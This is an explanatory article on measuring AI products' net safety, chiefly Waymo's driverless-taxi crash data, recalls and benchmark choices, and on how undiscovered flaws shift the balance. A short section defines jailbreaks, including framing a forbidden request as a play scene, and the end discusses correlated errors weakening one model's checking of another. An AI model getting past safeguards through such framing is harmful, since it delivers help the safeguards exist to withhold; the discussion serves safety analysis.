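# Net safety effects of AI products and the role of undiscovered flaws

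## What net safety and undiscovered flaws mean

The net safety effect of an AI product is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes, compared with what would have happened if people had gone without it. A product with a positive net effect, such as one that has fewer accidents than whatever it replaced, can still contain a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. The flaw may not have done any damage yet, or nobody may have connected the damage with it.

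Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In the autumn of 2025, those cars were running software that could make them pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo's engineers did not identify the fault until October, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The flaw led to no collisions, so the crash figures could not reveal it.

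### Counting harm against a baseline

Measuring a product's net safety effect requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the product. For a driverless taxi, the obvious baseline is human drivers on the same roads. Often there are several possible baselines, and they lead to different conclusions. A portable electric heater is safer than an open fire but more dangerous than a radiator, so whether it makes a household safer depends on which one it replaced. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, used a search engine or done nothing, and calling the chatbot "safer" means little without naming the alternative.

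The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison in its glossary, which defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A net safety effect also includes the harm the product averts, which marginal risk leaves out.

Measuring net safety also requires exposure, the amount of use over which harm is counted. Two drownings in a summer indicate a much lower risk at a beach with a million visitors than at a pond with fifty. Waymo notes that its fleet's collisions can increase as the cars drive more, even while the rate per mile falls. Miles are a natural unit for cars, but the choice is less clear for chatbots, where one can count conversations or users. If most of the harm falls on a few people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, the two counts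 will suggest quite different levels of risk.

With a baseline and a unit of exposure settled, the arithmetic is short. Write E for the exposure, b for the harm per unit of exposure under the baseline, and p for the harm per unit with the product. Then

net safety effect = E × (b − p).

As a hypothetical example, if human drivers injure four people per million miles and a driverless fleet injures one, then over ten million miles the fleet injures 10 people instead of 40, a net reduction of 30 injuries. Those 10 people may not be among the 40 whom human drivers would have injured, and some may have been hurt because of a fault that no human driver has. This calculation also handles only one kind of harm at a time, so adding deaths to broken wrists requires first deciding how many broken wrists are equivalent to one death.

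### Flaws and their triggers

A flaw is a property of a system that produces harmful behaviour under some condition, even if nothing has broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers cars that behave dangerously although every part works as intended, for instance because the specification left a gap and the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign. A flaw also need not have hurt anyone yet or involve ill will, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting flaws in AI products. Their definition is wider, since it includes anything that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even an unwritten policy.

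A flaw's trigger is the condition under which it produces harmful behaviour. For example, a torch that goes out below freezing has that flaw all year, but nobody can tell it from a sound one in warm weather. The user's behaviour can also be a trigger. The ISO draft includes foreseeable misuse among its "triggering conditions", such as when a driver believes that the automation is on when it is off.

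A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can trigger on purpose, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues define it. A loose stair tread and a lock that opens when the handle is pulled hard are both flaws, but only the lock is useful to a burglar. Longpre and colleagues, however, define "vulnerability" and "hazard" in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They add that security professionals commonly use "vulnerability" and safety engineers commonly use "hazard".

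Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after a developer has fixed or controlled the flaws it knows about. A mechanic who fits new brake pads does not eliminate the chance of brake failure, because the pads can wear out and a brake line he never looked at may be corroded. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the published standard that followed the draft, calls for separate evaluations of the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Evaluating the unknown scenarios is surely harder, since engineers have to estimate the risk from something they have not found.

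The standard allows some remaining risk. In the draft, a system is acceptable if its level of risk is not *unreasonable*, and one of the examples derives a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics, which again serve as a baseline.

### What the developer knows

An undiscovered flaw is a flaw in a product already in use that the developer has not identified, though other people may know about it. Security engineers call the worst kind a zero-day vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues explain that the provider does not know about such a flaw and therefore has "zero days" to repair it before an attacker can strike. Developers can also remain unaware of flaws found by well-meaning outsiders, since Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who come across flaws in AI systems often do not know where to report them.

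A flaw can be in one of three states. In the first, its trigger has never occurred in use, as when the torch has always been kept in a warm kitchen drawer. The flaw has caused no harm, so even a complete record of harm cannot reveal it.

Some undiscovered flaws have already caused harm, but nobody has traced the harm to the flaw. If a faulty torch goes out and its owner falls down the cellar steps, the hospital may record only a fall. Whether such a flaw distorts the estimate of net safety depends on how people collect the figures. A driverless taxi crash is added to the fleet's total whatever investigators conclude about the cause, so the total is right even if the flaw stays hidden. Injuries involving a chatbot aren't counted automatically, so if nobody connects an injury with a conversation, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

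A flaw remains effectively undiscovered if it causes a near miss that nobody understands. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, its monitoring picked up a car driving on past a school bus on 22 September 2025, but the company only later recognised this as the first known result of the flaw in its software.

In the remaining state, the developer knows about the flaw but has not yet fixed it. The flaw no longer counts as undiscovered. It can still hurt people, but the developer may be able to control it in the meantime. When Waymo learned that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, it restricted where and when they could drive while it worked on a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

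One way developers try to find flaws before ordinary use triggers them is red-teaming, in which experts deliberately search a product for failures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft. The red team there plays scammers and other attackers, but also typical chatbot users, because people with no bad intentions run into failures too. The red team finds the weaknesses and leaves the fixes to the product teams, so even a flaw it catches in a product already on sale will remain unfixed for some time after it is known.

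After a manufacturer in the United States identifies a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that describes the defect and the remedy. If the defect is in software, an update can fix it without a visit to a garage. The repair may come before or after the recall. Waymo decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, about two weeks after the corrected software had reached every affected car, but it filed the flooded-lane recall before the final remedy existed.

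### How often, and from what cause

People who hear that a failure is rare tend to conclude that it was a fluke. But how often a failure occurs is one question, and whether it has a stable cause is another. A systematic flaw is a flaw with a stable cause, so that the failure recurs when the trigger recurs. An isolated failure has no stable cause that would bring it back under similar conditions. An office printer can supply an example of every combination:

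| | Systematic (stable cause) | Isolated (no stable cause) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | The printer turns out blank pages whenever the date is 29 February | One garbled page in ten years, which nobody can reproduce |
| **Common** | The printer cuts off the last line of every page | Faint specks on many pages, never in the same place twice |

Over four years of daily use, the leap-day printer fails on one day in 1,461, which looks like excellent reliability. This is its ordinary failure rate, which divides failures by all use. Its conditional failure rate, which divides failures by encounters with the trigger, is 100%, because it fails every leap day. The ordinary rate is the right one for working out how much harm the printer has done so far, but it doesn't help someone who has to print a contract on 29 February, when every other printer of the same model will also print blank pages.

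An edge case is a situation that rarely comes up in use. A failure in an edge case may be systematic or isolated, and one has to look at the cause to find out which. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, described an example from Waymo's fleet. In May 2026, a car stopped at a police officer's hand signal, then drove on once passing vehicles had hidden the officer from view. Waymo knew of only one collision that had happened this way, but the failure was systematic because the software did not reliably retain the officer's command once he was out of view.

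The specks in the bottom right-hand cell are harder to classify than the table suggests. If they appear on so many pages, something presumably causes them, perhaps cheap toner, even though nobody can predict where the next speck will fall. A high rate of unrepeatable failures may well come from a systematic flaw that nobody has yet described in the right terms.

### Language models and jailbreaks

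The same difficulty arises with language models, which are AI models that learn from large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. A chatbot is a language model with a chat window and, usually, some filters around it. The model produces its answer piece by piece, normally selecting each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. A systematic flaw in such a model may not cause harm every time the trigger is present. It may only raise the chance of a harmful answer, say from one in a million to one in fifty, so getting two harmless replies to the same question is very little evidence that the flaw is absent. People also can't find the flaw by reading the model's rules, because most of its behaviour comes from training and was never written down as rules.

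Developers therefore add safeguards, which are training, filters or access rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene from a play. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests and narrow if it works for few.

Jailbreaks also show why a rare trigger is weak reassurance when the flaw is a vulnerability. Ordinary users might never type the odd arrangement of words that triggers the flaw, but once somebody finds it and shares it, its frequency depends on how often people choose to use it. Longpre and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

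## Measuring whether a product makes people safer

Driverless taxis have the most complete published measurements of any AI product's net safety effect. NHTSA requires companies to report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can easily calculate its crash rate. But the result can change a great deal depending on choices such as which crashes to count and which human drivers to use for comparison.

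### Choosing the harm and the baseline

Crashes are the obvious harm to count, but companies and ordinary drivers mean different things by the word. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, at first covered any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, mentions a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile per hour, and few human drivers would call the police about a bump like that.

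Researchers therefore prefer outcomes that both sides of a comparison record in much the same way, such as any injury, an airbag going off, or a serious injury or death. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, whether a passenger in its car or a cyclist the car hit.

Counting injuries also biases the comparison in favor of driverless cars, because they often travel empty between fares, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes they studied. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but that reduction doesn't mean the cars are any better at avoiding crashes.

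Most studies use all human drivers in the same area as the baseline. Critics object that this group includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it is no great achievement. Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare against either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. The first comparison is the relevant one for a net safety effect, since some of the drivers whom the taxis replace would have been drunk.

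The average driver may still be the wrong baseline for a taxi, because someone who hails a Waymo car might otherwise have hailed an Uber with a sober driver who knows the city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless services in San Francisco with a benchmark based on crash and mileage figures for human ride-hail drivers. Waymo, with about a million driverless miles, crashed less often than the human benchmark. Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors that stopped driverless operation in 2023, crashed significantly more often. The result therefore depends on the company as well as the benchmark, and a good record for Waymo does not show that driverless cars in general are safe.

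Waymo doesn't compare itself with ride-hail drivers in its regular figures because, it argues, no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Data are also missing for a stricter benchmark that Waymo uses in other safety research, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for it.

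### Matching roads, places and times

A fleet that keeps to easy roads will look safe compared with people who drive everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Researchers have to remove both because freeways account for some of the safest miles people drive as well as some of their worst crashes.

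Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose people crash five times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs. If a fleet drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 crashes per million miles, whatever the citywide average. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks this way, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area instead, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places Waymo didn't serve at the time.

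Time of day is harder to match. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for it. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because the fleet does more of its driving at night, comparing overall crash rates is unfair to Waymo.

The objection about easy roads is stronger for speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes (the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes). Slower crashes hurt people less, but Teoh and colleagues did not have mileage for each speed limit, so they could not say how much of the difference in injuries comes from slow streets and how much from the driving.

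### Correcting for unreported crashes

Companies have to report even small crashes, but people often don't report theirs, perhaps to protect their insurance premiums. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. To correct for this, the recorded rate is divided by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by nearly half. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary by city. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

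Teoh and colleagues reduced the companies' crash counts instead of adjusting the human figures. After removing duplicates, incidents on private land and cases in which a person was driving, they had 736 crashes from several companies. They read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes. They admit that the method is subjective, but their answers agreed with other information in the files, which showed that the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no".

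### Exposure and uncertainty

The next step is to divide by miles driven. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the matching human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. According to Waymo, the rates for the whole United States in 2022 were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Comparing a company's fleet with the lower figure makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

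Finally, the rate needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and its width depends mostly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Human drivers have had so many crashes that more data on them would hardly narrow it. Teoh and colleagues found 64 relevant Waymo crashes, enough to place the fleet's crash rate between 25% and 40% of the human rate. Only three of those crashes involved a bicycle. Waymo's rate for bicycle crashes was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data fit both a large reduction for cyclists and a large increase.

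Deaths are even rarer. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo drove would produce about one fatal crash. Waymo's fleet had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to use serious injuries instead.

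### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's first published comparisons with human drivers were based on a small number of crashes. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who gave Waymo email addresses, covered driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. ("RO" means "rider-only", with nobody in the driver's seat.) According to Waymo's page on the study, the driverless cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of about 85%.

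At 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 7.14 million miles comes to about three crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) puts the reduction in the same study at 80%, and one more injury crash would lower the earlier figure to that level. The reduction was smaller for police-reported crashes, at 55%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the earlier study to 56.7 million miles. This provided enough crashes to draw statistical conclusions about the more serious ones and to sort crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly.

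Kusano found no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 crash types. This is good evidence that common types of crash did not increase, but much weaker evidence for rare types, because a real increase could go undetected when the interval is as wide as the one for bicycles in the IIHS data.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's third-party liability claims with those of human drivers, matched by zip code. In these claims, someone other than the policyholder seeks compensation. At least four of the study's six authors had also worked on the first Waymo study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) recounts that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles,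 reductions of 88% and 92% compared with the human drivers.

A true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 claims could plausibly produce a count of two. But the 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance, so even an average of 7 would be a reduction of around 70%.

The insurance study also compared Waymo with a tougher baseline: people driving the latest cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. This weakens the objection that Waymo looks good only because it is compared with old cars. It doesn't address the objection about drunk and distracted drivers, because some people driving new cars are drunk or distracted too.

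Waymo's newest figures, which run through June 2026, put the fleet at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human benchmark at 3.77. The formula for the net safety effect then gives

271.3 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 841 fewer injury crashes.

There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo goes further in a September 2026 post, calling the data "unequivocal" and claiming that at least 841 people avoided injury.

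Saying "at least" 841 is too confident, because the figure depends on a correction for unreported crashes that comes from a national estimate with no confidence interval. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls to about 2.6 and the number of crashes avoided to roughly 510. Using the correction is probably better than leaving it out. Even without it, the fleet would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the direction of the result is not in doubt.

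### An analysis from outside the company

The main independent comparison of 2026, a preprint by Teoh and colleagues, covers Waymo's driverless cars in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Per million miles, the cars were in 1.28 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the fleet's rate was 3% higher than the human one, on the strength of two crashes. Waymo's own figures make San Francisco its *best* large market, with 90% fewer injury crashes. Most of this disagreement is about the human drivers, as the injury rates from the two sources make clear:

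| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Waymo cars, according to Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 1.42 |

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times as high as the IIHS one. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference, since without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the rest presumably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, while the IIHS figure includes quieter places across the bay. If so, the IIHS benchmark is the one that is unfair to Waymo. But the benchmark can vary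 fivefold, which is a reason not to take any exact percentage too seriously.

A harsher test compares Waymo's own count, which includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues left out, with the IIHS benchmark for human drivers, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Both choices make Waymo look worse. The comparison also mixes different years, but Waymo's rate is still lower by 47% in San Francisco and by half or more in the other three cities. A reasonable choice of benchmark therefore seems unlikely to reverse the result for injuries.

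The IIHS analysis has independent authors and methods, but not all of its data is independent. The mileage comes from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough. The companies also write the crash accounts, sometimes with parts blacked out. IIHS has professional ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for studies like this one with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer among its "research partners".

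None of this suggests that the figures are wrong. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human one only if it had driven fewer than 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million it reported. Waymo could also have left out crashes, but the law requires it to report them, and the other driver or the police will often know about a crash that hurt somebody. But in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale but warns that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

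Waymo's crash rate already includes the contribution of the employees who can help a car remotely when it gets stuck. These helpers are part of the product, so the objection that the cars are not really driving alone doesn't change the net safety effect. If Waymo cut the number of helpers per car, however, the existing record would describe a different product. The federal files don't show how much the helpers do, because they don't distinguish between advising a car and steering it remotely.

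A crash record may not carry over to a new city or a new software release. In his paper on insurance pricing, Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk, and he uses a statistical model to calculate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own crash record and how much it should give the average for all cities. Even with about 116 million miles of driving across four cities, the weight for a city's own record was only 0.12 to 0.46. A low crash rate in Phoenix is useful evidence about Miami, but an insurer would want to see some driving data from Miami too.

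### Comparing crash types without mileage

Other companies don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate comparable crash rates. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead examines what kinds of crashes automated driving systems (ADS) have, which doesn't require mileage. (Jang gives a personal email address and no employer.) The paper covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, from every company that files reports with NHTSA, and compares the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers.

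Jang used a language model to classify each crash by type from the company's account. Because companies report many trivial bumps, he filtered the crashes in several ways and accepted a difference only if it persisted under every filter. Two differences met this standard. For driverless vehicles, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

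These numbers don't say how often any of this happens. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every kind, the mix would stay exactly the same. In symbols, the share of one type of crash is its rate divided by the rate of all crashes, so

ratio of shares = (ratio of rates for that type) ÷ (ratio of rates for all crashes).

Without mileage, Jang can measure the left-hand side but neither of the rates on the right.

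A crash type's share of all crashes can be a misleading measure of its risk. In the IIHS data, bicycle crashes made up 4.7% of Waymo's crashes and 1.2% of human drivers' crashes, almost a fourfold difference. But Waymo's rate of bicycle crashes per mile was only 1.19 times as high, and that difference could be due to chance. The share was larger largely because Waymo had so few crashes of other kinds.

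Where mileage data are available, the two methods agree. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's single-vehicle crash rate was 0.15 times the human rate, and its overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of shares of 0.47, which is within Jang's range.

Jang also compared how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing more vehicles to hit driverless cars, even if driverless cars were no better at avoiding the vehicle in front. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary when struck, but that is an indirect check.

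The crash accounts are a weaker source than they look. Recorded contact points showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the company's accounts. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The finding about single-vehicle crashes holds after a similar check, but the one about turns is less secure because the official records can't be used to measure how accurately the model identifies turns.

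In the same data, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.

### Acceptance rules and the distribution of risk

A regulator who trusts the measurements still has to decide whether the results are good enough. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe two rules for this in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*.

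The first rule, *positive risk balance*, requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths in total than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Because the human-driven vehicle must be state of the art, this test is stricter than a comparison with everyone on the road. The insurance study's baseline of drivers in the latest cars is therefore closer to it than Waymo's usual benchmark is.

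The other rule, often called GAMAB from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), compares a new system with existing or previous ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder's definition requires the new system to exceed the safety and performance of those systems, which is slightly more demanding than the name suggests.

The two rules can disagree when the previous system was already automated. Suppose a software update raised Waymo's rate from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 1.0. The fleet would still have a positive risk balance against human drivers, whose rate is 3.77. But if the previous system is the old software, the update would fail the second rule. That seems right, since people would be hurt who would have been safe under the old software.

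A product can pass both rules while helping most people and harming a few. Over a given distance, a hypothetical self-driving fleet might reduce injuries to people in cars from 300 to 100 compared with human drivers, but increase injuries to cyclists from 20 to 40. Total injuries would fall from 320 to 140, so the fleet would pass the first rule. It would also pass the second if "globally" means "overall", which is the natural reading. Yet the cyclists' risk would double, and they would gain nothing because they weren't in the cars.

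There is still a serious argument for accepting this fleet. Banning it would spare 20 cyclists from injury but result in 200 more injuries to people in cars, and it is not obvious why a cyclist's broken leg should count ten times as much as a passenger's. Many people also cycle on some days and take a taxi on others, so the fleet would lower their overall risk of injury.

However, the cyclists had no say, unlike the passengers, who chose to get into the car. More importantly, there are usually options besides this fleet and no fleet. The company could perhaps make its cars pass cyclists more slowly, but a rule based only on the total gives it no reason to do so.

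A regulator could also require that harm per mile not rise for any group. That would protect the cyclists in the example, but it is hard to apply to real data. Someone who checks 11 separate groups at the usual 95% level has about a 43% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the product changed nothing. For a small group, such as the cyclists in the IIHS study, there may be too little data to detect a real increase. It seems more sensible to use the total to decide whether a product may operate, and to require the company to investigate and fix a rising risk for any one group.

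Current evidence suggests that Waymo's fleet differs from the one in the example. Its latest figures show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected under the benchmark, and 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. These figures cover far more driving than the IIHS data, which include three bicycle crashes, but they come from Waymo and use its benchmarks.

The gains are uneven. Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were only 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for those at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

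Driverless taxis also affect the safety of people who share the streets with them but never ride in them. Every comparison above assumes that a mile in a driverless taxi replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Some trips may replace a bus ride or a walk, and the empty miles between fares add traffic. Teoh and colleagues warn that enough additional traffic could reduce the benefit or even reverse it. At Waymo's own rates, the fleet would have to drive more than five times as many miles as it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes as it prevented. At the IIHS rates for all reportable crashes, the break-even point is a little over three times.

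## How an undiscovered flaw changes the balance

The formula for the net safety effect, E × (b − p), puts all of a product's harm into a single rate, p. To see what an undiscovered flaw does to the balance, it helps to take the flaw's harm out of p and give it a term of its own. Let p now stand for the product's ordinary harm rate, which covers everything except the flaw. Let f be how often the trigger occurs per unit of exposure, and h the average harm each time it occurs. Then

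net harm prevented = E × (b − p) − E × f × h.

If conditions change while the flaw remains, the calculation has to be done separately for each month or year until the developer fixes the flaw, and the results added together. After the fix, h is zero and only the first part of the formula remains.

### The break-even point

The flaw exactly cancels the product's benefit when

f × h = b − p.

Exposure drops out, because more use multiplies the gain and the loss alike.

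A hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis covers 100 million miles a year. Human drivers on the same roads would have 4 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet would have 0.8 if not for a flaw in its software, so without the flaw it would prevent 100 × (4 − 0.8) = 320 injury crashes a year. The flaw makes the cars misread a certain kind of temporary road marking. They encounter such a marking once per million miles, and one encounter in ten ends in an injury crash. The flaw therefore causes 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10 injury crashes a year, which reduces the fleet's net benefit to 310 fewer crashes.

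To cancel the gain, the flaw would have to cause 3.2 injury crashes per million miles, 32 times as many as it does. Even if every encounter with the markings ended in a crash, the total would fall short of that, so the markings would have to be more common. A flaw that bad would be hard to overlook, since it would raise the fleet's crash rate from 0.8 to 4.

When a product's safety margin is thinner, a smaller flaw can cancel its benefit. If the fleet's ordinary rate were 3.9 instead of 0.8, the break-even point would be 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, and the road markings alone would eliminate the benefit.

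A flaw is worth repairing even when the overall balance is positive. Taking the first fleet off the road for a year would prevent 10 crashes but allow 320 that the fleet would have prevented. Repairing the software would prevent the same 10 crashes each year without losing the fleet's safety benefit.

### What the measured balance already includes

A fleet's measured crash rate often already includes the crashes caused by undiagnosed flaws, so making a further deduction for those flaws would count the same crashes twice. The company in the example would measure 0.9 injury crashes per million miles, including the 0.1 caused by the road markings. It would correctly calculate a benefit of 100 × (4 − 0.9) = 310 fewer injury crashes, even though nobody at the company knows about the markings. When an engineer eventually traces 10 crashes to the markings, the benefit for that year is still 310,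 though the engineer now knows it could have been 320.

The measured balance leaves out flaws that have not yet been triggered and harm that nobody recorded or connected with the product. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported concern that the stalled cars could block firefighters and police on their way to emergencies. If an ambulance got stuck behind a stalled taxi and the patient died, a count of crashes would not include the death.

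A crash record also may not predict safety in new places, with new software or with new users. Suppose the invented fleet expands to a city with roadwork on half its streets, where a car meets the temporary markings 20 times per million miles. The same flaw causes 2 injury crashes per million miles there and cancels more than 60% of the benefit, even though the cars have not changed.

### Copies that fail together

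The calculation so far treats each encounter with the trigger as a separate accident. Human error works roughly this way, since one driver's poor eyesight doesn't affect the driver in the next lane. But the cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so a condition that makes one car fail can make every car that encounters it fail, perhaps all in the same hour.

Triggering the flaw in many cars at once need not change the average number of crashes. If the trigger were a citywide phone network failure instead of the road markings, and it happened once in ten years and affected 1,000 cars, the flaw would still average 100 triggers a year. If one in ten led to an injury crash, there would still be an average of 10 crashes a year. But all 100 crashes would happen in one afternoon, and the record would show no sign of the flaw in the other nine years.

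The average number of crashes rises if failures make one another worse. Drivers can steer around one stalled car, but a thousand stalled at once block junctions and one another, and people swerve into oncoming lanes to get past. If that raised the chance of an injury crash from one in ten to four in ten per stalled car, the afternoon would bring 400 crashes, or an average of 40 a year over the decade. Testing one car and multiplying the result by a thousand would miss this increase.

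Something similar happened in the San Francisco blackout, though with traffic jams instead of a wave of crashes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, so even a test under real conditions could have missed the problem.

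Some of the taxis were blocking other taxis, according to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing that kind of jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that manages each car separately.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can update its whole fleet, while human drivers have to learn the same lesson one at a time. After the blackout, Waymo began updating all its cars with information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively.

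### Different models, same errors

A fleet can guard against a shared flaw by having another company's system check its software. Suppose the checker misreads 10% of the temporary markings. If its errors are unrelated to those of the fleet's software, it will catch nine in ten of the dangerous encounters and cut the crashes caused by the flaw from 10 a year to 1. If it tends to misread the same markings as the fleet's software, and misses 60% of the dangerous encounters, those crashes will fall only to 6 a year.

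For language models, the evidence points towards the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

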